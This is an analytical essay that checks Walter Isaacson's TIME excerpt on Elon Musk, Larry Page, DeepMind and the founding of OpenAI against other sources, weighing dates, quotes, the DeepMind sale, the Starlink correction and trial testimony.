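# Walter Isaacson's TIME excerpt on Elon Musk, Larry Page, DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI, compared with other sources

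## What does the excerpt say, and what does it rest on?

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* is an article by the American biographer Walter Isaacson about how Elon Musk came to fear artificial intelligence and what he did about it. TIME put it online on 6 September 2023 and printed it in the issue of 9 October as *The Control Key*. Isaacson adapted it from his book *Elon Musk*, which Simon & Schuster published on 12 September. The excerpt runs from a conference in 2012 to the founding of Musk's own AI company in 2023.

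Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Larry Page co-founded Google, and Musk used to stay at his house in Palo Alto, California. Demis Hassabis, a former video-game designer, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. Sam Altman, a software entrepreneur, founded OpenAI with Musk and others in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and now leads it. DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Isaacson, a former editor of TIME and former head of CNN, teaches history at Tulane University. He had already written biographies of Steve Jobs and Albert Einstein.

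Without its scenery, the excerpt comes down to ten claims that someone could check. In the order in which Isaacson tells them:

1. Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012. Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory and told Musk to add AI to the list of catastrophes that a Mars colony might outlast.
2. Musk promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could watch what it was doing.
3. At Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013, he and Page argued over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Page called him a "specist" (more often spelled "speciesist"), someone who favours their own species without good reason. Other sources put the Napa argument in July 2015.
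4. At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the sale.
5. Page agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX.
6. Musk held dinners about AI safety, and in May 2015 he warned President Obama about AI in a one-to-one meeting and suggested regulation.
7. At a small dinner in Palo Alto, Musk and Altman decided to found OpenAI as a nonprofit that would publish its software and counter Google.
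8. Musk broke with OpenAI in 2018, after its team refused to let him fold it into Tesla.
9. In February 2023 Musk summoned Altman to Twitter and challenged him to justify turning a nonprofit that ran on donations into a business. Altman offered him shares, and he declined.
10. Musk founded xAI to pursue AGI himself.

Isaacson presents these events as causes and effects. Page shrugs off the danger at the party, and Musk is "therefore" dismayed when Google moves to buy DeepMind. The council disappoints Musk, "so" he starts the dinners. If the party came after the sale, Page's response there can't explain Musk's dismay.

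The excerpt itself shows that Isaacson tells some events out of order. He describes OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, then Musk's resentment at having paid for OpenAI and been left out, and then Musk's confrontation with Altman, which he dates to February. A reader who takes the paragraphs in order will think that GPT-4's release provoked a meeting that happened a month earlier.

Isaacson's accounts also differ a little on when Musk began to worry about AI. In the excerpt, Hassabis raises the danger of AI, and Musk sits silent for almost a minute taking it in. But in a public interview at The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. (2023), two weeks after the excerpt appeared, Isaacson said that Musk came out of college with three missions, one of them to keep AI from harming humanity, because he had read too much Isaac Asimov. He told Apple News much the same about Asimov's robot stories.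 The excerpt leaves out this earlier worry, but both accounts can be true if a vague worry from science fiction hardened after the factory visit.

### What Musk feared in 2023

Isaacson was present for the last part of the story. In March 2023 Musk texted him that they had to talk in person, and they met in Austin, Texas, at the house of Shivon Zilis, an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and the mother of two of his children. They left their phones indoors in case someone used them to listen in.

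In Isaacson's account, Musk asked, "What can be done to make AI safe?" Musk reasoned that total human intelligence was levelling off because people were having too few children, while computer intelligence was growing exponentially, so machines would eventually have far more brainpower than people. AI systems were also learning to improve their own code, which he thought could lead to the "singularity", when AI forges ahead on its own, too fast for anyone to control. He thought this might come sooner than expected. He concluded that he should spend his time both getting SpaceX's Starship rocket flying, so that people could settle Mars before an AI catastrophe, and starting an AI company.

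In Isaacson's paraphrase, Musk also worried that chatbots from Microsoft and Google might absorb what he called the "woke-mind virus", that self-learning systems might turn hostile to humans, and that bots might flood Twitter with disinformation and financial scams. Isaacson doesn't rank these worries, though they range from human extinction to Twitter spam.

Nor was fear the only motive in play. Musk owned data that his rivals lacked: more than a trillion tweets, and video from Tesla's cars at 160 billion frames a day. (At The Economic Club of Washington, D.C., Isaacson made that eight billion. He also had Ukraine invading Russia, so his spoken figures need some caution.)

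In April 2023 Musk gave the xAI team, led by former DeepMind researcher Igor Babuschkin, three goals: to build a bot that writes computer code, a politically neutral competitor to OpenAI's chatbots, and "a maximum truth-seeking AI". He hoped that a system that cared about understanding the universe would probably want to preserve humanity, because humans are an interesting part of it. Isaacson responds only with a comparison to the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but he should have questioned the argument further. Curiosity might give a machine a reason to keep some people around, but not to keep them all or leave them free. Musk also did not explain how his engineers would train a machine to be curious.

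Altman thought Musk believed at least some of what he said, though Altman had good reason to resent him. He told the journalist Kara Swisher that Musk was a jerk, then said, "I think he does really care." Isaacson was more guarded when Musk's sincerity came up in Gizmodo's *“He Has His Apocalyptic Moods” Walter Isaacson on Elon Musk*, saying that Musk has apocalyptic moods but that they don't last all day.

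SpaceX absorbed xAI in early 2026, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). By 1 December, SpaceX was discussing an all-stock merger with Tesla, according to SatNews' *SpaceX and Tesla Advance All-Stock Merger Talks Amid AI and Chip Push* (2026).

### How Isaacson worked, and who is speaking

Isaacson set his terms in a phone call of about an hour and a half. He wanted to spend one week a month with Musk for two years and sit in on every meeting, and Musk would neither control the book nor read it in advance. Musk agreed. Isaacson said at The Economic Club of Washington, D.C., that Musk kept to these terms and that he himself was kept out only of highly classified discussions, such as those with General Milley.

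Musk did not edit the excerpt, which gives it some credibility. But Isaacson's access to him began in 2021, and the first eight of the ten claims concern 2012 to 2018, so for those Isaacson relied on what people remembered. Even for the confrontation of February 2023, after his access began, he doesn't write that he was present.

According to the publisher's description of the book, quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes (2023), Isaacson interviewed Musk's family, friends, coworkers and adversaries. A critic in The New York Review of Books (2024) went through the 129 interviews that Isaacson lists and found that most were with friends, investors, executives and managers. The critic judged the result "dominated by Musk's voice and point of view".

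Few of the excerpt's statements about the early years have a named speaker. Hassabis says he and Musk "hit it off right away" and that he visited the rocket factory. Musk says Obama "got it" but was never going to act. Musk also says he wanted OpenAI to be like Linux, the free operating system that no company owns. Altman's verdict on Musk comes second-hand, through Swisher.

Isaacson narrates the rest, stating the $5 million and the motive for it as fact. He gives no source for the safety council's single meeting, or for how the OpenAI team turned down the merger with Tesla. He puts some remarks in quotation marks, as when Musk tells Hassabis over Skype that "Larry" should not control the future of AI. But he doesn't identify who passed on that line, which could have come from at least three people (Musk, Nosek or Hassabis).

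The Napa argument is the most lopsided case. Isaacson quotes whole sentences from Musk, including "I f-cking like humanity, dude", but paraphrases Page except for one quoted word, the insult. He never quotes Page as a source anywhere in the excerpt. Fortune (2023), which retold the quarrel the week the book came out, attributed the account to what Musk had told Isaacson. That seems right, though a guest at the party could have supplied some of it.

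TIME ran the excerpt without notes. The book's notes only list the sources for each chapter, so readers can't tell from them which interview supports which sentence. Elizabeth Lopatto ran into this problem when she reviewed the biography for The Verge in *How the Elon Musk biography exposes Walter Isaacson* (2023). She found that the notes for the Ukraine chapter listed interviews with Musk and two people who work for him, an associate's emails, text messages from a Ukrainian minister that Musk had provided, and news stories. None of the news stories supported the chapter's most dramatic sentence.

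### The Starlink correction

That sentence concerned Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's army depended on after Russia invaded in 2022. Isaacson wrote that one night in September 2022 Musk secretly ordered SpaceX engineers to cut off the service within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Ukrainian drone submarines on their way to attack the Russian fleet then "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly", he wrote. CNN and *The Washington Post* carried the story on 7 September 2023, the day after TIME published the AI excerpt.

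Musk immediately denied this, saying that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to switch it on. On 8 September Isaacson wrote that "the Ukrainians THOUGHT coverage was enabled all the way to Crimea", and that they were wrong. Hetzner (2023) reports in *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one controversial detail* that Isaacson admitted his own mistake a day later, writing, "Based on my conversations with Musk, I mistakenly thought" that Musk had first decided the policy on the night of the attack. *The Washington Post* corrected its extract, and Simon & Schuster told *The Washington Times* (2023) that future editions of the book would include the correction.

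Isaacson told The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. that Musk phoned him that night while Isaacson was at a high-school football game in New Orleans, and that he took the call under the bleachers. Musk kept repeating that he was not going to allow the attack. Those words could equally have meant that he was switching something off or refusing to switch it on. The mistake may therefore have come less from Musk's memory than from what Isaacson inferred from his words, and there was no second witness to correct the error.

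Isaacson mistakenly placed a decision on one night when, by Musk's later account, it had been made earlier. He had heard that story as it happened, whereas the stories about Napa and DeepMind were already most of a decade old when he began work on the book.

Isaacson's correction had the same weakness as the original passage, since it said only that Musk "now says" the policy came earlier. Lopatto objected that Isaacson could have interviewed Ukrainian and American military sources but had instead taken Musk's word a second time. Isaacson argued that his main point still held, because Musk had the power to make the attack fail either way. That is a fair point about power, but it doesn't help establish when Musk decided what. Still, it would be a stretch to dismiss a 670-page book over one passage, particularly one that Isaacson corrected within two days.

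In July 2025 Reuters cited three people familiar with the command who said Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in other areas, including Kherson, as Ukraine tried to retake them. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) carried the story, and SpaceX called it "inaccurate", according to dev.ua. The report concerns a separate episode and doesn't make the Crimea passage accurate, but it does suggest that Musk's denials need checking as much as his stories do.

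### What can test the excerpt

Eyewitnesses can establish that an event happened, who was there and roughly what was said. They are much less reliable about dates, and friends of one side tend to remember that side's best lines. Hassabis is the most useful eyewitness for DeepMind. A second biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, drew on extensive interviews with him for *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*.

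Having several sources makes reporting stronger if the sources are independent, but five people who all heard a story from Musk amount to one source. The *New York Times* account of the Napa argument, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reprinted, describes how the guests reacted as they dispersed for the night. This suggests that someone other than Musk and Page talked to the reporters.

An email written at the time is the best evidence for dates and for what people told each other before anyone knew how things would turn out. It is weaker evidence of motive, since people write emails to persuade. Selection is also a problem, because OpenAI (2024) chose what to include in its timeline of the break with Musk and published it while he was suing the company.

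Sworn testimony carries penalties for lying and is subject to cross-examination, and it is most convincing when it hurts the witness's own case. Musk testified in April 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, his lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Axios's *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he argued AI was safe only out of the hands of people trying to make money from it, and later conceded that xAI is a for-profit company. He also retold the Page and Obama stories under oath, but his testimony doesn't independently confirm them. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety.

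## Did Larry Page call Musk a speciesist, and when?

Page almost certainly called Musk a speciesist, but the best evidence puts the argument in July 2015, about eighteen months after Google bought DeepMind, and not in 2013 as Isaacson has it. Unlike Musk's meeting with Obama, the quarrel took place in front of other guests. One guest has described it in print under his own name, and *The New York Times* spoke to two guests, one of whom may be the same man.

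### Who was there

The earliest account is in *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI. Tegmark attended a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, threw in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. After cocktails, Page and Musk began a "long and spirited debate" about AI that lasted into the small hours, while a growing group of guests listened and joined in. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Tegmark writes that Page "at times" accused Musk of being "specieist", which suggests that he used the word more than once.

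Tegmark had some reason to favour Musk, who had pledged money for the institute's AI safety research that January. But he clearly liked Page and called Page's case eloquent. He published his account only two years after the party, long before Musk sued over OpenAI.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 80 people, including the two guests, for *Ego, fear and money* in *The New York Times*. The article describes a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday at a Napa Valley resort, where he and Page sat down by a fire pit next to a swimming pool. Page, who has had trouble with his vocal cords for years, made his case in a whisper, and some of the more than 30 people at the party moved closer to hear. Many seemed "gobsmacked, if amused", and took it for the sort of esoteric debate that often breaks out at Silicon Valley parties.

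The two accounts may not be fully independent. Metz and colleagues don't name their two guests, and like Tegmark, they use the odd spelling "specieist" and present Page as a digital utopian. They may have interviewed Tegmark or read his book. But the fire pit and the whisper aren't in Tegmark's account, so Metz and colleagues probably had at least one other source.

Musk had told the story on television by April 2023. Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist* covers his interview with Tucker Carlson, in which he recalled long talks about AI safety at Page's house in Palo Alto. When he told it under oath three years later, Axios called it an "oft-told story".

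### The date

Isaacson sets the argument at "Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley", but another passage in his book, which the blogger Philip Greenspun quotes at length, places that year's party on the other side of the country. It says that Riley rented "an ersatz castle in Tarrytown, New York" for Musk's forty-second birthday, in June 2013, and invited forty friends.

Other writers also support the account of a castle party. Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published in spring 2015, describes one with sumo wrestlers and a knife-thrower, and Afflictor's *He Rents Castles And Sumo Wrestlers For His Parties* quotes a review that mentions the party. Sebastian Mallaby, drawing on Hassabis, also places the June 2013 party in Tarrytown and says Page approached Hassabis about DeepMind there. Musk could have held a second birthday party in Napa that year, but none of these writers describes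 one.

So Isaacson probably has either the place or the year wrong, and much more likely the year. Tegmark gives an exact day, and Metz and colleagues agree with him on the month, year and valley. Tegmark's invitation is also easier to explain in 2015, after Musk attended his institute's conference that January, than in 2013, before the institute existed.

Musk's recollections support this, though less precisely. In November 2023 he complained to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Elon Musk*, that Page had called him a speciesist, and said that "at the time Google had acquired DeepMind", which would date the remark after January 2014. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk testified about a 2015 meeting. This report may not be independent evidence, because its definition of "specieist" matches the one in Metz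 and colleagues almost word for word, and the year could have come from them too.

Isaacson may have run two arguments together. He writes that in 2012 Musk began raising the dangers of AI with Page "almost obsessively" when he stayed at Page's house. Page may well have called him a speciesist on one of those nights, but the accounts of those talks come from Musk, and none dates the insult to a particular night before the sale of DeepMind.

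Either way, the party came too late to explain why the sale dismayed Musk. The private arguments could explain it, and there is some evidence for them from before the party. Fortune's article on the break notes that Vance had already written that Musk feared Page might be naively working on "the end of mankind". The article also repeats Isaacson's 2013 date.

The corrected date places Musk and Page's quarrel by the fire pit after Musk had lost the fight over DeepMind. Metz and colleagues describe him as angry about the loss, which may have made him harsher toward Page.

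### What Page argued

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesist" in 1970, by analogy with "racist", to criticise the way people treat animals. Page extended it to machines, but the accounts differ on what he was defending. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) quotes Musk's sworn version most fully.

| Account | Page's view | What made Musk a speciesist |
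|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. If people leave digital minds free, the outcome is almost certain to be good. | Treating some life forms as inferior because they are made of silicon |
| Metz and colleagues | People will eventually merge with machines. Many kinds of intelligence will compete for resources, and the best will win. | Favouring humans over future digital life |
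| Isaacson | Machines that surpass people would be the next stage of evolution, and a conscious machine would be just as valuable. | Bias in favour of his own species |
| Musk under oath (Reuters) | If AI wipes out all humans, that is fine so long as AI survives. | Caring about humans more than AI |

Someone could hold the view Tegmark attributes to Page and still find the one in Musk's testimony monstrous. In Tegmark's account, Page predicts that life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that things will go well if people don't try to stop or enslave digital minds. His main worries are that "AI paranoia" will delay this or lead to a military takeover of AI. Nothing in the account suggests that Page would be indifferent if free digital minds turned out to kill people. The disagreement is then largely about facts, and Musk was right to ask why Page was confident, though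 Tegmark doesn't record an answer.

In Isaacson's version, Page and Musk disagree about value. Page asks why a copy of consciousness in a machine would be worth less than the original, and Musk answers that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe. Isaacson also has Page ask why it would matter if machines "surpassed" humans, and places this question right after Musk's warning about extinction, so it reads as a reply. But being surpassed is much milder than extinction, as in chess, which people still play decades after computers surpassed them.

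The argument from value also works only if the machines are conscious. If a machine feels nothing, it has no interests to discount, so preferring people to it isn't a prejudice. Yet Tegmark remembers Page saying at dinner that evening that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. Page may have meant only that consciousness won't affect what machines do. If he meant that it doesn't affect their value either, he needed another reason for calling Musk prejudiced.

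Musk's testimony goes furthest. He said that he asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?" and that Page answered this would be fine if AI survived. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), the accusation is that Musk ranked humanity's survival above AI's. If Page did say this, his accusation was confused. A person can object to machines killing humans without thinking humans are better than machines, just as a Belgian can object to a French massacre of Belgians without thinking Belgians are better than the French. The accusation has more force against someone who would enslave digital minds, or stop anyone from creating them, only because they ran on silicon. That is close to the dispute Tegmark describes.

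Musk's account of Page's views has also varied. He told Carlson that Page wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible and wasn't taking safety seriously enough. He told Fridman that Page "did not care" about safety and had "yelled" at him, which is hard to reconcile with the whisper that Metz and colleagues describe. In July 2024 he told the psychologist Jordan Peterson, as Benzinga reported, that Page thought everyone would eventually upload their minds to computers and become robots, though Musk added, "if I'm not misspeaking". Uploading would at least be an attempt to preserve people in another form, so it isn't the same as letting AI wipe them out.

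Page may have said all of these things over years of late-night talk. The prediction that the best intelligence would win a competition for resources is fairly close to the sworn version, since it leaves open what happens to the losers, and Musk took it to mean that humanity was doomed. But the harshest version is also the latest, and it comes from a plaintiff whose fear of Google was part of his case. Neither Tegmark nor Metz and colleagues report that Page accepted human extinction.

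One public remark by Page counts against it. According to Fortune, he said in 2014 that Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called that "a worthy goal". Someone who thought human extinction was fine would have little reason to want a backup, though Page might have spoken more carelessly in private.

Metz and colleagues quote Hassabis and Altman directly, but they give Page's side only in paraphrase, apart from that one quoted word. The trial reports by Reuters, Roytburg and The Philadelphia Inquirer don't include a response from him. Page doesn't confirm or deny the insult in any of these accounts, or explain what he meant.

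### "I f-cking like humanity, dude"

The best-known line of the argument, "I f----ing like humanity, dude", comes from Isaacson, who has Musk say it right after "Well, yes, I am pro-human". Neither Tegmark nor Metz and colleagues report the line, though both accounts give Musk's side of the debate. Fox Business took the quote from the book and put it in a headline.

Musk has since recalled other retorts. He told Fridman he had asked, "well, what team are you on, Larry?" In court he said he had called Page's indifference to extinction insane, and Courthouse News quotes his reaction to being called a speciesist as "This is nuts". He could have said all of this in one long argument, but anecdotes also change in this way when they are told often, and Musk's may have already changed for the better by the time Isaacson heard it.

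A retelling that has Musk speak the line at the 2015 party combines Isaacson's dialogue with a date from Tegmark or the *Times*. The combination is correct if Isaacson described the right party but gave the wrong year. Even then, it makes the line look better attested than it is, because the witnesses who support the 2015 date don't corroborate the line.

### How the friendship ended

Metz and colleagues report that Musk later called the insult "the last straw", and that he and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. The two men had been close until then. Page told Vance for the 2015 biography that Musk was "kind of homeless" and would email to ask if he could stay the night.

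Musk has more often said that Page cut him off for recruiting Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI researchers, to OpenAI. He told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed" and "refused to hang out with me anymore". He told Fridman that the friendship ended over OpenAI and that recruiting Sutskever was "the key moment". He repeated this in a deposition in September 2025 and at the trial, where he testified that Page "refused to speak to me ever again". *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* (2026) gives the same explanation.

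The two accounts differ on whether Musk finally ended the friendship because Page called him a speciesist, or Page ended it because Musk recruited Sutskever.

The second story is more convincing. Musk and Page both attended the first meeting of DeepMind's safety board on 14 August 2015, less than a month after the party, so the insult hadn't ended all contact, though they may no longer have been friends. Musk also had a strong reason to emphasize the insult in court, since he was telling the jury that OpenAI existed because of it. Yet he gave Sutskever as the reason Page stopped speaking to him.

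Both may have played a part, with the friendship cooling after July and ending when Sutskever left Google. The break can't have been widely known, because Fortune listed the pair in 2016 among business leaders who were secretly best friends. Musk told Fridman that he would like to be friends with Page again and hadn't seen him "in ages".

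## Did Musk try to stop Google from buying DeepMind?

Musk tried to stop the sale, but he seems never to have made DeepMind a firm offer. He pleaded with Hassabis and tried to raise money with his friend Luke Nosek, but Google bought the company anyway. Musk had also helped bring about the sale by telling Page about DeepMind.

### The lunch at SpaceX

Isaacson's account broadly agrees with that of Metz and colleagues. Musk and Hassabis met in 2012 at a conference that, according to Metz and colleagues, was organized by an investment fund run by Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind. Hassabis toured SpaceX, and over lunch in the canteen Musk explained why he wanted to settle Mars. Hassabis then brought up AI. In both accounts, Musk was speechless, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

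The two accounts differ on what Hassabis said. In Isaacson's, AI is another possible catastrophe, like war or an asteroid strike, and so another reason to go to Mars. In the other, Hassabis says the Mars plan will work as long as superintelligent machines don't follow people there, which makes AI a flaw in the plan. The second argument is better, since machines clever enough to destroy humanity on Earth could presumably build a rocket. It also explains why Musk would invest in an AI company instead of building rockets faster. But Musk still saw Mars as a refuge from AI in 2023.

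Hassabis was looking for investors at the time and was good at finding a subject that would interest each one. He told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to use chess as his "hook" because Thiel loved it. A threat to Mars was an excellent hook for Musk, but Hassabis could still have been sincere. In 2011, his co-founder Shane Legg had called AI his "number one risk for this century", according to tianpan.co (2026), a blog with a long summary of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

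Musk testified in April 2026 that he had worried about AI since childhood, according to *Elon Musk appeared more petty than prepared*, Lopatto's (2026) report for The Verge on his first day of testimony. The wording is Lopatto's, so Musk may have said something vaguer. The claim fits with what Isaacson said in interviews about Musk and Asimov. It doesn't quite contradict Metz and colleagues either, since they write only that Musk hadn't thought about "that particular danger".

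Lopatto also reports that Musk testified a conversation with Page got him involved in AI safety. If Musk meant the Napa argument of July 2015, he was wrong, because he had already pledged money for AI safety research in January 2015. He may have meant an earlier conversation with Page.

### The $5 million

Only Isaacson gives the size of Musk's investment. Metz and colleagues write that he invested, and tianpan.co says that he "wrote a cheque". Isaacson's figure is plausible. DeepMind raised more than $50 million before the sale, so Musk would have supplied a little under a tenth of the total.

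Isaacson writes that Musk invested in DeepMind to monitor its work. Metz and colleagues write that he wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology, a motive that is hard to distinguish from ordinary enthusiasm for a promising startup. The investment made little sense as a way to reduce the danger, because money speeds up a company's work and a small shareholder can't stop it. Nosek had a seat on DeepMind's board, but none of these accounts lists Musk as a member. Musk had also broken his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run. When Google bought DeepMind, he made a profit and lost his stake.

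### How Page found DeepMind

Isaacson writes that Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after the lunch. Mallaby says Musk bragged about his investment, according to *Book review*, a review of *The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong. Metz and colleagues don't mention Musk in this part of their account. They write that Page saw a demonstration of DeepMind's system playing Atari games and "wanted in".

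Mallaby also describes Page's approach to Hassabis at Musk's birthday party in Tarrytown in June 2013, when the two men walked in the castle grounds. Page argued that Hassabis could spend most of a career building the computing infrastructure that AGI would need, or he could use Google's. "Why don't you take advantage of what I've already created?" he asked, as tianpan.co quotes him. (The blog puts the castle in Napa and the party in the autumn, so its details need some care.)

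All three accounts can be true. Musk could have told Page that the company existed, the demonstration could have persuaded him that it was worth buying, and the party gave him a chance to ask. If the demonstration came before the party, it must have been private, because DeepMind didn't publish its Atari results until December 2013.

This makes Musk's part in the story more awkward than the excerpt suggests. He tipped off the eventual buyer and then hosted the party where the buyer made his pitch. Isaacson writes that Musk was dismayed to hear of Google's plans about six months later.

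### The sale

DeepMind was short of money. It had set out to raise $65 million in a round that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, was going to lead. Then Nosek, a partner there, phoned Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to say his partners had changed their minds. Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, put in $13.6 million and Founders Fund $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million. tianpan.co seems to date this to 2013, but according to the *Book review*, Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

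Accounts of when Google began pursuing DeepMind also differ by about a year. The main talks took place in autumn 2013, but Metz and colleagues, citing three people, write that Google and Facebook were trying to acquire DeepMind "by the end of 2012". They connect this to an auction in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students sold their services to Google for $44 million. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out. Hassabis had always told his staff that the company would stay independent, but he decided that he couldn't compete with those prices.

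Metz and colleagues may be dating the first signs of interest in DeepMind, and the other sources the negotiation. That would fit with Musk having told Page about DeepMind in 2012. Their date could also be a mistake for the end of 2013, since they go almost straight from it to Google's offer.

DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google and Facebook at the same time. Facebook offered a lower price per share but large bonuses for the founders, according to tianpan.co. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg wanted to buy DeepMind* (2024) reports that Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later said Hassabis "did a very good job of playing me off" against Google to get a good price.

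Suleyman tried to keep the early conversations on research budgets rather than the price. Google's negotiator, Don Harrison, then proposed to pay about $10 million for each of DeepMind's thirty to forty core staff, or $300 million to $400 million in all. The founders replied that the company was worth about twice that. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, inspected DeepMind's code, and the deal became public on 26 January 2014.

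Google didn't publish what it paid for DeepMind, so the figures come from people who talked to reporters. Fortune gave $500 million in 2023, and its interviewer cited about the same figure when interviewing Hassabis in 2026. Metz and colleagues and tianpan.co give $650 million. The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* gives a range of $400 million to $650 million.

The highest figure looks best supported, because Mallaby, like Metz and colleagues, interviewed people on DeepMind's side of the deal. The lower figures may have leaked during the negotiations, or they may leave out part of what Google paid, such as staff retention bonuses.

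DeepMind's founders also required that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. tianpan.co adds a third condition, that DeepMind would stay in London and control its own research. Zuckerberg wouldn't agree to the first two, according to Metz and colleagues.

Another reason Hassabis turned Facebook down was that he wanted "somebody who really understood why AI would be bigger" than other technologies. He tested Zuckerberg over dinner by bringing up virtual reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as excited about those. But computing power probably mattered most. The *Book review* concludes that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough of it, and adds that he disliked spending his time on fundraising. Page's pitch in Tarrytown had addressed both concerns.

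### The counter-bid

In Isaacson's account, Musk and Nosek tried to raise money to block the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they went into an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

Fortune and Business Insider also report the quote, but both credit Isaacson, so they don't confirm it independently. Mallaby's book is a better check, because he interviewed Hassabis, who was on the other end of the call, for more than thirty hours. In tianpan.co's summary of the book, Musk says the same sentence to Hassabis and works quietly with Nosek to find the money. But Mallaby could have taken the sentence from Isaacson, since his book came out two and a half years after Isaacson's.

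None of these accounts quotes Nosek. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed Hassabis, describe Musk's anger at losing DeepMind but don't mention a counter-bid. So the attempt probably happened, but the details about the closet and the hour on Skype come only from Isaacson, who doesn't name his source.

It is less clear whether Musk made an offer. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, describes a "bidding war" in 2014 between Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's founders. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in the *Book review*, that Musk "tried to buy DeepMind" in early 2014, and he calls the attempt a bid. But according to tianpan.co, DeepMind's board never received a term sheet (a short document setting out an investor's or buyer's price and conditions) from this effort. If that's right, the board had no bid from Musk to weigh against Google's.

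To match Google, Musk and Nosek needed about $650 million, and Nosek's own partners had declined to lead a funding round a tenth of that size. The *Book review* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies. But they did so after investors had begun to take AGI much more seriously, and by 2023 they had taken billions from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Musk's motive is also in dispute. Mallaby writes that Musk wanted DeepMind "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", and that if he couldn't build AI himself, "he wanted nobody to do so". Mallaby's main source is Hassabis, who had fallen out with Musk by then. According to *Google: The AI Company*, tmfnk's notes on a podcast episode, Musk planned to merge DeepMind with Tesla. The notes are weak evidence, and someone may have confused this with his later proposal to fold OpenAI into Tesla.

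Still, Mallaby's suspicion has some basis. The only objection Isaacson quotes is to Larry Page controlling AI, not to one person controlling it. A successful bid would have given Musk himself a good deal of control.

The excerpt omits how the failed bid changed Musk's opinion of Hassabis. According to Mallaby, Musk later denounced Hassabis as an evil genius, citing as evidence his past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of the people Musk was suing, gave a similar account when he testified in 2026. The Verge reports that Brockman recalled a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman, and that the first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

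### The safety board

Isaacson writes that Page "initially agreed to create a 'safety council'" with Musk as a member, which makes it sound like a favour to Musk, but DeepMind's founders had demanded the board as a condition of the sale. 9to5Google quotes an article saying that some time after the sale Hassabis was setting up an ethics board "inside Google", which sounds less independent than what the founders had asked for.

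The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, report that it took place in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson names five people who attended, along with "a few others". Three of the five worked for Google (Page, Hassabis and Google's chair, Eric Schmidt), and the other two were Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

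Isaacson writes that Musk decided the council was "basically bullsh-t" and so began hosting dinners on AI safety, reached out to President Obama, and then turned to Altman. The dates rule out most of this explanation, because the council met in August. Musk met Obama in May 2015, by Isaacson's own account, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Altman was emailing Musk about a new AI lab in May and June. Musk may have lost patience earlier, while he waited for Google to convene a board it had promised in January 2014, but Isaacson attributes his actions to the council meeting.

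Hassabis had a different grievance about the meeting. In Mallaby's account, which the *Book review* quotes, he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they heard out DeepMind's plans only to "double-cross him" by putting what they had learned to use at OpenAI. Altman's emails partly support this account, because they show that Musk was already discussing a rival lab before the meeting, which is a serious conflict of interest for someone overseeing DeepMind. But this also means he can't have got the idea for the lab from the meeting, even if he learned something useful there.

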